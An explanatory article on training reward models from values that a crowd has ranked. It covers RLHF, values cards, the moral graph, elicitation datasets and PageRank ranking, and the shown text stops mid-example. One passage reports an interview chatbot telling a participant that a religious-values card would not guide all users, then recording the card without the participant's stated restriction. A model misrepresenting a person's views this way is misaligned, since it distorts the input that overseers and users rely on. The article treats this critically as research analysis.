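# Training a reward model from values ranked by a crowd

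## What it means to score a response against a crowd's values

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers of language models use these scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. The score usually estimates how much people would like the response. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has argued that it should instead estimate how well the response carries out values that many people have settled on. People settle on these values by first saying what an AI should take into account when it answers a given prompt, then comparing those values with one another.

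Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord set out the idea in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 post for the Meaning Alignment Institute. OpenAI gave the institute a grant for the project. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) gathered values from 500 Americans and combined them into a single structure. They left training a model on that structure to future work, so scoring responses against those values is mainly a plan.

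### Reward models and comparisons

Most reward models for language models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model to many crowdworkers' comparisons of pairs of texts. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good response is. An engineer can write a formula for a machine's energy use and have an algorithm minimise it, but there is no such formula for good advice to a worried parent.

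Lambert and colleagues use the term "reward model" because the score serves as a target for optimisation, and they do not consider it an accurate picture of human values. The optimisation methods come from control engineering, where a reward function usually has a definite best behaviour, but a model of what people prefer does not have one.

The usual training data, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes them, are pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. (A person who judges responses in this way is a rater.) Turning the marks into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

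$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, in which the rater chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\ln P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives two responses the scores 2 and 1. The formula puts the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one at $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the rater prefers it and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the rater prefers the other. Each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the other, and the changes are larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

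The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73, as does any other pair one point apart, so a score from a model trained purely on comparisons has no natural zero. The scores rank responses to a prompt, and a bad response can rank first if the others are worse. Developers also tend to fit one model to everybody's comparisons without recording who made which. This practice, called pooling, causes separate problems when raters disagree.

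A comparison also leaves out the rater's reason. In one of the three prompts in the 2024 study, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son "behave properly" when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. A rater might see two replies, one with a timetable and penalties and one that suggests finding out what the boy dislikes about homework, and pick the second. She may believe that parents should understand their children's reasons, or she may have found the timetable too long or disliked its tone. The dataset entry is the same in every case. Klingefjord and colleagues raise this as a problem for auditing, because anyone with access can inspect an RLHF dataset, but it is hard to see which values a given annotation stands for or what other values it also reflects.

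In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that records of choices mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether ambition or other people's expectations drove the choice. Economists have tried to clean such records, for instance by leaving out choices that people make while addicted. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to leave out already requires a view of what is good for people, which the preferences cannot supply. This is a fair reply, and it supports asking about values at some point, but it does not yet favour any particular way of asking.

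### Considerations, values cards and the moral graph

Alternatively, people can state the reasons themselves. A consideration is something that participants, the people who contribute or rank values, say a response to a given prompt should take into account. A single word such as "honesty" is a poor consideration because two people who endorse it may look for quite different things in a response. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore put each value on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what a person attends to when choosing by that value. They call each item on the list an attentional policy.

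An item belongs on a card only if attending to it matters to the person for its own sake. The paper's example is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. You check that the place is open and look for one that allows the intimacy you want, but only the desire for intimacy reflects your values.

One card from the homework prompt is titled "Igniting Curiosity". According to its summary, ChatGPT should awaken real curiosity in the user and help the user awaken it in others, here the boy. The list below the summary has three items: "moments when the user's eyes light up with interest", signs that the curiosity is genuine, and chances to steer the user towards what they love. A rater could check a reply against this card far more easily than against the bare word "curiosity", though the card is a little awkward for the purpose because nobody reading a typed reply can see the user's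 eyes. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which values they themselves would use, and they concede the general difficulty that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best ones for a human being.

A set of cards doesn't show which value to follow when two conflict. The moral graph adds this guidance by joining cards with directed links. Each link means that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given moral context. A moral context is a short description of the morally relevant aspect of a situation, such as advising someone in distress. Value $v_a$ counts as wiser than $v_b$ in a context if a person who has learned to choose by $v_a$ no longer needs $v_b$ there. This can happen because $v_a$ makes clear what was important about $v_b$ all along, or because it balances $v_b$ against something else that matters.

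Where motivation was the issue, participants linked the card "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", which they judged wiser. According to the authors, both cards aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity leads to it more effectively. Participants did not link "Igniting Curiosity" to a value about a healthy family environment. Moving between those two would mean deciding that something different was important, which the authors consider a shift of focus rather than a gain in wisdom. The whole graph had 85 values and 100 links. Each link records participants' judgement, and would stand even if research on children and homework pointed the other way.

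The letters $C$ and $V$ change meaning between the 2023 post and the 2024 paper. In the post, a moral graph relates users $U$, prompts $P$ and considerations $C$ through votes $V$ and links $E$. In the paper, it is the collection $(S, C, U, V, E)$, where $S$ stands for scenarios (the prompts), $C$ for moral contexts and $V$ for values.

A reward model needs only a small part of the crowd's ranked values to score a response. A consideration set contains the considerations that participants, through their comparisons, have singled out as the ones a response to a given prompt should meet. Choice theorists use the same term for the options a person looks at before picking one. Here, the set contains reasons for choosing among options, and the options are the responses. The two senses are easy to confuse because Klingefjord and colleagues based the format of the values card partly on research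 into how people form sets of options.

### The three parts of the proposal

In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a reward model that would predict, for any prompt and output, whether the output represents a wise value, whether that value is a suitable choice from the moral graph, and whether the output carries it out well. Its post divides this task into a function $f$, a function $\Gamma$ and an estimate of how well the output carries out the value.

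The function $f$ takes the whole graph $G_M$ and a prompt $p$ and returns the part of the graph that bears on the prompt:

$$f(G_M, p) = G_m, \quad G_m \subset G_M$$

Prompts are compared by moral similarity, which can differ from similarity of topic. A manager's question about an employee who ignores every deadline may be closer to the homework prompt than a question about how to explain fractions to a 10-year-old. Edelman and Klingefjord suspected that existing language models could judge moral similarity well and that a small amount of human data would confirm this, but the post reports no test.

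The function $\Gamma$ takes that part of the graph and returns the wisest considerations in it:

$$\Gamma(G_m) = \{c_i, c_j, \dots\}$$

$\Gamma$ outputs the consideration set. The post calls it the only significant challenge of the three, because simply counting votes may choose different considerations than a rule that follows the links further. The authors saw a possible trade-off there between democratic legitimacy and wisdom.

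The remaining step is to estimate how well a particular output applies the chosen considerations. An adherence score is such an estimate for a single consideration. The post suggests asking people to rank outputs by how well they use a given consideration to respond to the prompt. It also suggests having a language model judge outputs, as in Constitutional AI, where a model compares responses using a short list of written principles. A language model used in place of a human rater is called a judge model.

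The post gives the estimate of execution no symbol. With $e$ for it, and $y$ for the output, the score is

$$s(p, y) = e\big(p, y, \Gamma(f(G_M, p))\big)$$

Because the functions are nested, if $f$ retrieves the wrong part of the graph, $\Gamma$ will select from the wrong considerations, and an output can earn a high score by applying them very well. Participants' judgements enter the formula only through $G_M$, and raters' judgements only through $e$, so a representative sample of a country could build the graph while a single judge model does all the scoring.

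### The homework example

Three considerations for the homework prompt will serve as a running example. They are invented, and simpler than real values cards.

- A: The response should help the parent set firm rules and keep to them.
- B: The response should help the parent understand the child's reasons for refusing.
- C: The response should help the child take responsibility for his own work.

Consideration A is closest to what the parent asked for. B and C both treat the request as incomplete, because the parent asks how to *make* a boy behave but not why he refuses. A reward model of this kind could therefore favour responses that depart from the user's wording. The institute expected this, and wrote that a "wise" AI might not always obey directly but would have better ideas in the end. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues still considered it an open question whether users would like such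 a model.

If $\Gamma$ returned B and C, the earlier reply proposing a timetable with penalties would score low however clear and courteous it was. The reply suggesting that the parent find out what the boy dislikes about homework would do well on B, but it would do well on C only if it also gave him some say in when and how he works. If $\Gamma$ returned A alone, the order would probably reverse, even though no rater had changed their mind about how well either reply carries out A, B or C. A change in the graph can therefore be enough to change the order, whereas in ordinary preference training a developer would have to collect different comparisons. A parent who objects to the result can also dispute a specific step, either the choice of B over A or the claim that the second reply meets B.

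That advantage depends on how developers build the system. According to the 2023 post, a chat interface could show which values cards applied to a response and how participants had selected them. This works if the system keeps the consideration set as a separate output. If one network learned to imitate all three parts and returned only a single number, users could not see the reasons for the score, much as with a conventional reward model.

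A rater asked how well a reply meets consideration B may still favour a longer or warmer reply. It seems reasonable to expect that asking specifically about B reduces the influence of length and warmth, but the 2024 study did not test this. It compared participants' opinions of two ways of collecting values, and had no adherence scores to compare with ordinary preference labels.

### Plans for training, and one trained model

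*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the first moral graph, described training as the next step. The plan was to use the graph much as Constitutional AI uses a constitution, either to generate synthetic training data or to train a reward model. A human reviewer or a prompted language model would score each completion against the lists on the values cards.

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues divided the work of aligning a model to human values into eliciting the values, reconciling them and training the model. Their paper covers only the first two in full, but it sketches two routes for the training. In one, annotators or a language model rate how well each completion adheres to the highest-ranked value for its context. In the other, the developer generates a completion for each value that applies and orders the completions by the position of their values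 in the graph. The second route needs no raters, but it assumes that every completion carries out the value it was generated for. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether either route is viable. Their paper includes a sample conversation in which values cards guide the replies, but those replies came from GPT-4 with special prompts, without any training on the graph.

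Later that year, the Meaning Alignment Institute released a trained model, *WiseLLama-8B*. According to its model card, the developers fine-tuned a small Llama model on synthetic conversations, using a chain of prompts rather than a crowd to work out what deserved attention in each user's situation. They used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The release shows that a developer can train a policy on explicitly written considerations, but it doesn't test a reward model that scores responses against values a crowd has ranked. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues still listed as a problem that structured models of value in general were mostly theoretical and had few implementations.

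## Deciding what to ask people for

The questions a developer asks people limit what a reward model can later score. In the homework example, a person's choice between two replies to the parent gives the developer a training label, but not the information needed to build a consideration set. The developer could get material for a consideration set by having someone spend 15 minutes explaining what matters when advising parents, though that person wouldn't have judged any reply. Developers have collected comparisons of responses, ratings, written reasons, votes on statements, and values cards with judgements of which value is wiser.

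### Judgements of responses

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons that Meta released. For this dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and the median person made 67 comparisons. A developer can use comparisons like these directly in a reward model's loss function.

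A comparison can only show which of the offered responses a person prefers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model only produces secular replies, comparisons will not reveal that some people prefer faith-based ones.

To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using responses they had chosen to differ in values. They also collected ordinary responses from 21 language models. People varied widely on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. The models' English responses fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.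 When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the method Community Alignment uses, raised that figure to 60%. In the homework example, if all four replies suggested finding out what the boy dislikes, the comparisons couldn't show that some parents want firm rules.

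Ratings record how strongly a person likes each response. A developer can turn ratings into rankings but can't recover ratings from rankings. Rating is harder work than choosing, though, and two people who like a response equally may give it different scores. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models. Participants rated responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, including a survey about themselves, or about £10.50 each. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom.

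Ratings leave out the person's reason, just as comparisons do. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how easily an outsider can guess that reason wrongly. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two responses politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the other sounded snarky and that asking the user to rephrase "in English" was dismissive. An outsider might have guessed that the annotator preferred the longer response because it was more complete. The Community Alignment dataset includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. Written reasons take extra time, and people can be wrong about what moved them, but developers can draft considerations from them.

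### Statements and values cards

People can also say what they want without judging any response. On Polis, an online deliberation platform, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. This method needs no language model and can find broad agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten teams that tried ways of gathering public views. One team, Collective Dialogues, had participants produce guidelines on subjects including vaccine information. Every guideline from its US participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

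A popular statement can be as vague as the word "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues point to "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", two statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used Polis to write principles for a model. A vote for the first statement doesn't show how much fun should matter when a parent is worried.

Values cards supply that detail but cost more. Each person spends about 15 minutes being interviewed and judging which values are wiser, and the language model processes roughly 35,000 tokens (pieces of words) per person. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute estimated that a worldwide study with 100 prompts would cost $50,000 for participants and computing.

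| What people give | What it records | What it loses | Cost per person | Where it is useful later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Which response a person prefers | The reason, the strength of the preference, and any response not on offer | $28–90 an hour in Community Alignment | Training a reward model directly |
| Ratings | How much a person likes each response | The reason; scales differ between people | About £10.50 in PRISM, survey included | Training, and checking a trained model |
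| Written reasons | What a person believes decided the choice | Influences the person didn't notice | Writing time on top of the comparison | Drafting considerations |
| Votes on statements | How many people support a wording | What each voter means by it, and when it applies | Voting time, with no language model needed | Choosing general principles |
| Values cards and "wiser" judgements | What a person attends to, and which value people think improves on another | How well any actual response does | About 15 minutes and 35,000 tokens | Choosing the consideration set and guiding adherence scores |

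No single row of the table supplies both the considerations and the judgements of how well responses carry them out.

### How the moral graph study worked

The 2024 study is the fullest trial of values cards so far. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited their 500 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious prompts: the parent's question about homework, a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants to know what she should do, or a question about what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

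A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Most people begin with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot could ask follow-up questions to find the value behind it. It could ask what good thing a rule protects. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admire who does, and what that person paid attention to. The chatbot also had instructions to check that each item mattered for its own sake. A separate prompt then turned the conversation into a values card, which the participant could revise. According to the paper, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

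Before showing a new card, the software searched for an existing one that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it fitted. This kept the graph down to 85 values. Almost all participants (95%) felt that the merged card represented them well, although some of them were approving wording from someone else's interview.

The links came from short stories. GPT-4 grouped related cards, identified what two values had in common, and wrote about a fictional person who moved from one to the other. Each participant read three of these stories, chosen because they were close to the participant's own value, and said whether the person had become wiser: yes, no or not sure. The researchers used stories because they meant something specific by "wiser" and didn't want participants to just vote for the value they preferred.

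In the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, the researchers discarded a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of the 71 possible links with enough votes at that stage, disagreement about the direction led them to drop only two. The graph in the 2024 paper has 100 links.

### What participants thought of it

Participants liked the process. In the follow-up survey, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix to the paper describes this 89% as the share who endorsed the winning value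 ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can think a result fair and still prefer their own value.

For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on Polis, each with 300 people representative of the United States. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, which asked for general rules for a chatbot. The other asked about the abortion prompt and started from 25 answers that participants in the main study had given the chatbot. On every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, more people agreed after the moral graph process than after Polis.

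The second deliberation makes this a fairer comparison because both groups considered the same subject. But one group had a personal conversation with an interviewer that kept asking what mattered to them, while the other voted on a list of short statements. A patient conversation may make people feel heard regardless of how their answers are used. Giving some participants the same interview without the cards or the graph would have helped to show how much the conversation alone contributed.

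Participants also judged the process without having lived with its results. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledged this and expected satisfaction to fall once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### Where the interview can go wrong

A chatbot that helps people articulate their values can also attribute views to them that they didn't express. Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview, in which the participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have an abortion. They present it as a success because the chatbot got the participant past a slogan and drew out what they pay attention to.

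The end of the interview is less reassuring. The chatbot offered a card titled "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians only, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the participant refused again. The chatbot then asked only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value. The printed card has no such restriction. The chatbot's assurance also doesn't fit the project's purpose, which was to find values for one model that everybody would use.

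The participant had considered the broader value and rejected it, even if their objection was the kind of ideological commitment the interview is supposed to look beneath. Training a reward model on that card would count the participant as a supporter of something they had refused twice. This may be an unusual case, since the paper reports that people whose first answers were more ideological felt no less well represented than others. But a satisfaction survey is a weak check, because people may not notice when a card has left something out. Independent readers could compare a sample of interviews with the finished cards.

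The stories raise a similar concern. In the one about discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the fictional person that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more strongly than discipline alone, so participants read an argument for one side before voting. The small number of disputed links could mean that people agree about wisdom, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real accounts from participants' conversations instead. An easier check would be to write each story in both directions and show the two versions to different people. If most readers of both versions said yes, the links would reflect the writing more than the readers' values.

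An interview about values may also favour people who find it easy to talk about themselves. The software reduces this advantage by writing every card in the same polished style, but the less a person says, the more the model has to fill in. The study doesn't show how much this matters, because the researchers balanced the sample by age, sex and politics but not by education.

### Do people reward what they say they value?

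Even an accurate record of someone's values might not predict which responses they like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the PRISM data. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, helpful, safe, creative and well written, that they present several viewpoints, and that they reflect the participant's values. Then, in each conversation, participants rated up to four responses to the same opening prompt. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

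If stated priorities guide ratings, people who care more than others about factual responses should give more credit for them. Whether they did depended on how the researchers measured each quality. The researchers first used features that a computer can count, such as numbers and names per hundred words for factual content, and found an average link between priorities and ratings close to zero. They then used other participants' impressions of the model that had written the response, and found that people who put more weight on a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that others found strong in it. The effect was small. In an analysis that included both measures, each standard deviation of stated importance added 0.85 points on the 100-point scale to the credit a person gave for the quality.

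Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had a much larger effect. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length. Lists and headings also raised ratings, and refusals lowered them. Some participants had written comments asking for shorter or longer answers, and these concrete requests did match their behaviour. When people had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, length raised their ratings less in later ones.

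Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person had rated higher. Their baseline, a single model fitted to everyone's ratings, used features of the responses but no information about the person. It was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to features of the text | −0.23 (−0.45 to 0.00) |
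| Add stated priorities, applied to others' impressions of the models | +0.02 (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.26) |
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) |
| Use a more flexible model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information | +1.11 (0.73 to 1.52) |

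Stated priorities therefore did not detectably help predict people's choices. Weights learned from a person's own other ratings did no better, changing accuracy by −0.02 points, so the failure is not specific to what people say about themselves. The median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual taste well.

Developers usually test reward models by whether they agree with people's choices between responses. A model that followed people's stated values faithfully could do badly on such a test, because those values can differ from the choices people make. Whether that counts against the model depends on whether one trusts the stated values or the choices more.

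The stated values may be poor data. Participants gave average importance scores of 87 to 90 out of 100 to helpful, factual and well-written responses, so the scores give little guidance on what to do when these qualities conflict. Participants also gave the scores before seeing any responses. Psychologists have long argued that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have mattered. If that happened here, a policy trained on stated values would produce responses that people approve of in principle but dislike when they get them.

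Alternatively, the ratings may be the poor data. A parent could sincerely believe that an adviser should help her understand her son, and still give the timetable a higher score because it is longer and neatly laid out. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that choices mix values with impulse, and this would apply to her rating too. On this view, a reward model built on values should disagree with quick ratings, because its purpose is to correct them.

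The evidence for this second reading is weaker than the effect of length suggests. The PRISM researchers had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, and their software detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. Some participants therefore probably meant to rate longer answers higher. Blaming the ratings whenever they disagree with the stated values is also risky, because then no rating could ever show that the values were wrong.

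Neither reading fully explains why the match improved with the measure of quality. The result is a good reason to avoid building a reward model from general importance sliders. It is much weaker evidence about values cards, because nobody in PRISM was asked what a response to a particular prompt should consider, and the most specific statements in the data, the requests about length, did match the ratings. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would deliberately vary the qualities of responses and ask people beforehand about the same qualities in both abstract and concrete terms. It would also be useful to show people where their ratings contradict their stated values and ask which they stand by.

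### Learning principles from people's reasons

A developer can combine statements and judgements. Bell and colleagues built a method for writing a constitution, of the kind used in Constitutional AI, from two sources. One is the reasons annotators gave for preferring one response to another in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. The other is the instructions PRISM participants wrote for an AI in their own words.

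The method handles reasons and general statements in broadly the same way. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more general principles, and software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing. The language model then summarises the most central principles in each group. The final selection favours principles that best predict the annotators' original choices if they came from reasons, and groups whose members are closest in meaning if they came from general statements. The study's constitution took five principles from each source.

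Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from preferences alone. Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people judged single principles without knowing which constitution they came from. They showed no clear preference for either set and rated the older method's principles as somewhat fairer. The researchers conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, and that it can be worth more than its principles taken separately.

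The new constitution differed from the old one in using written reasons and in adding general statements from PRISM, so the 80% preference for it may not be due to the reasons alone. The PRISM statements may have mattered more. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these subjects are much more common in the PRISM statements than in the annotators' reasons. Fairness, for instance, appears in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the reasons. Bell and colleagues explain that people have little occasion to mention a kind of good behaviour that the model already shows. Testing a constitution built from the reasons alone would have shown what they contribute.

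The researchers also trained two copies of a small language model, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias.

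This method is cheaper than interviewing people because it can use existing comments. But the contributors never see or compare the principles that the software makes from their words. Bell and colleagues say that the scores used for selection shouldn't count as public support, and that the people affected should discuss and ratify the result. For a reward model, the output is a list of possible considerations that participants would still have to rank for each prompt.

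### Who takes part

All these methods depend on who answers. To reach beyond the usual crowdworkers, PRISM recruited samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment does better on language, with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English, though it covers only five countries.

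Kirk and colleagues tested how a skewed sample affects the choice of a model. They drew groups of 100 people from the American participants, let each group choose the model it rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked that model. When only men chose, the result was worse for the population as a whole. When only white people chose, non-white participants were worse off, even though the average for the whole population looked slightly better than with a representative group. These groups were choosing among finished models, but a crowd that ranks values could leave people out in the same way.

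Online recruitment introduces bias. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how models behave. The moral graph study also recruited online, so its high approval figures may partly reflect who signed up. Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little access to digital technology. Including them may not be enough if the tools work badly in their languages. A team in the Philippines, for example, found that speech-recognition software struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Researchers could compare values collected by a chatbot across languages only if it interviewed people equally well in each one.

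Many of the teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that their interview reaches values more stable than opinions, but they interviewed each person only once. Interviewing the same people again some weeks later would show whether they produce the same cards.

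## Choosing which values apply to a prompt

The 2023 proposal left open how to build $f$, which finds the part of the moral graph relevant to a prompt, and $\Gamma$, which picks the wisest considerations from that part. In the 2024 study, Klingefjord and colleagues chose a method for each step and used these methods to list winning values and to guide replies from GPT-4.

### Matching a prompt to a context

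A language model wrote the graph's moral contexts from the prompts, and participants saw these contexts when they judged the links. To use the graph in a new conversation, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model describe the context of the conversation so far. Software compared this description with the contexts on the links and retrieved a winning card for the closest one. GPT-4 then reasoned about which items on the card applied and wrote a reply.

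A model could describe the homework prompt as "when a child lacks motivation" or as "when a parent wants to set rules". Both are fair descriptions, but they could lead to different parts of the graph. The first would probably lead to the link from discipline to curiosity, while the second might lead to links about authority, or to nothing useful. The wording of the context can therefore decide much of the outcome before the votes have any effect. Klingefjord and colleagues say that language models already identify moral contexts well, but they give no error rate. Researchers could measure one by asking several people which contexts fit each of a few hundred prompts, and checking whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

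A search for the closest context always finds one, even if it is barely relevant to the prompt. For example, a graph built from prompts about homework, abortion and the January 6th riot contains nothing about dividing an inheritance between siblings, so the closest context might be one about family conflict. The paper acknowledges that a moral graph may do poorly in situations very unlike those people have faced, but it describes no minimum similarity for a match and no fallback, so a developer would need to add both. When no context is close enough, the system could use an ordinary reward model and add the prompt to a list for future participants. This would fit the Meaning Alignment Institute's original plan, in which the process could run continuously as new cases arise.

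The context can also change during a conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice on a hard question and then starts to panic, which makes a different value apply. The system therefore has to repeat the match at every turn, and the reward model has to take the whole conversation as its prompt. In the paper's sample conversation, a parent says that their son won't take the Ritalin a doctor prescribed, then that he hates how it makes him feel, and later that they feel overwhelmed. The matched contexts appear beside the replies, so a reader can follow how the cards were chosen. The conversation is only an illustration, because one of the paper's authors played the parent.

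Two contexts can apply to a prompt at once, as when the overwhelmed parent also has a son who refuses his medicine. The authors argue that values from different contexts support one another instead of competing, since each applies at its own moment. But each link compares two values within a single context, so the graph contains no judgement about whether comfort or practical advice should come first. A developer could put both winning values in the consideration set and balance them in the scoring, or ask participants about the combined situation.

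### Do the cards suit some prompts better than others?

Matching contexts is useful only if a card suits some situations better than others. In the one part of the 2024 study that bears on this, each participant saw a mix of cards from people who had chosen the same prompt and people who had chosen one of the other two, then selected the cards that would be wise to apply to their own prompt. Participants selected cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the other prompts 38.3% of the time.

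Participants selected some cards that came from prompts other than their own, and Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. If they do, a developer could use a graph built from a few prompts to guide responses to many others.

The same figures could also mean that the cards do little to distinguish one situation from another. A card about ChatGPT helping people think clearly would suit almost any prompt. If most cards were like this, participants would select them equally often wherever they came from, and a reward model would learn little from them about how situations differ.

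It is hard to choose between these readings because the software filtered out the cards most likely to seem out of place. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes so far and the 12 newest, ranked all 24 by their similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the closest six. Someone who had chosen the homework prompt would therefore see a card from the weapons prompt only if it resembled a value they had just expressed.

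An average can also hide strong differences between cards. Suppose two cards come from the homework prompt. Participants select the first 60% of the time for homework and 16% for abortion, and the second 16% of the time for homework and 60% for abortion. The two cards average 38% for each prompt, even though each card clearly suits one prompt better than the other.

The same moral context can also arise in different prompts. Both the parent and the girl considering an abortion could be in distress, so a card that works for both prompts might still apply only to people in distress. A better test would show people randomly chosen cards with a stated context, then compare how often they select the same card in different contexts. If the context made little difference, a developer could drop $f$ and use the same values for every prompt. The result would be close to the short constitution that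 the moral graph was meant to improve on.

### Votes, links and PageRank

Once $f$ has found the relevant part of the graph, $\Gamma$ has to rank the values in it. In the homework example, A is to set firm rules, B is to understand why the child refuses, and C is to help him take responsibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 participants each name one of these values, and that A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and C gets 20. Suppose also that when participants compare pairs of these values in the same context, a majority judges B wiser than A and a majority judges C wiser than B, but nobody compares A with C.

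Counting direct votes selects A. The 2023 post suggests this kind of count for a developer who wants to maximize democratic legitimacy, but its version also credits a value when someone judges it more comprehensive than another.

A developer could instead ignore the votes and use only the majority links. C wins because it is the only consideration that no majority judged less wise than another. This rule can return several values, which suits $\Gamma$ because its output is a set. In the real graph, for example, participants did not rank "Igniting Curiosity" against the value about a healthy family environment, so both could win. But the rule also returns any value that nobody has compared with another.

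Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method that Google's founders and their colleagues devised for ranking web pages. To see how it works, imagine someone wandering around the graph. At each step, they have an 85% chance of following a link from their current value to a wiser one, and a 15% chance of jumping to any value at random. The 0.85 is called the damping factor. C has no link leading away from it, so from there the wanderer always moves to one of the three considerations at random. A value's score is the share of time that the wanderer spends on it in the long run. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three scores,

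$$a = 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{c}{3}$$

$$b = 0.05 + 0.85\left(a + \frac{c}{3}\right)$$

$$c = 0.05 + 0.85\left(b + \frac{c}{3}\right)$$

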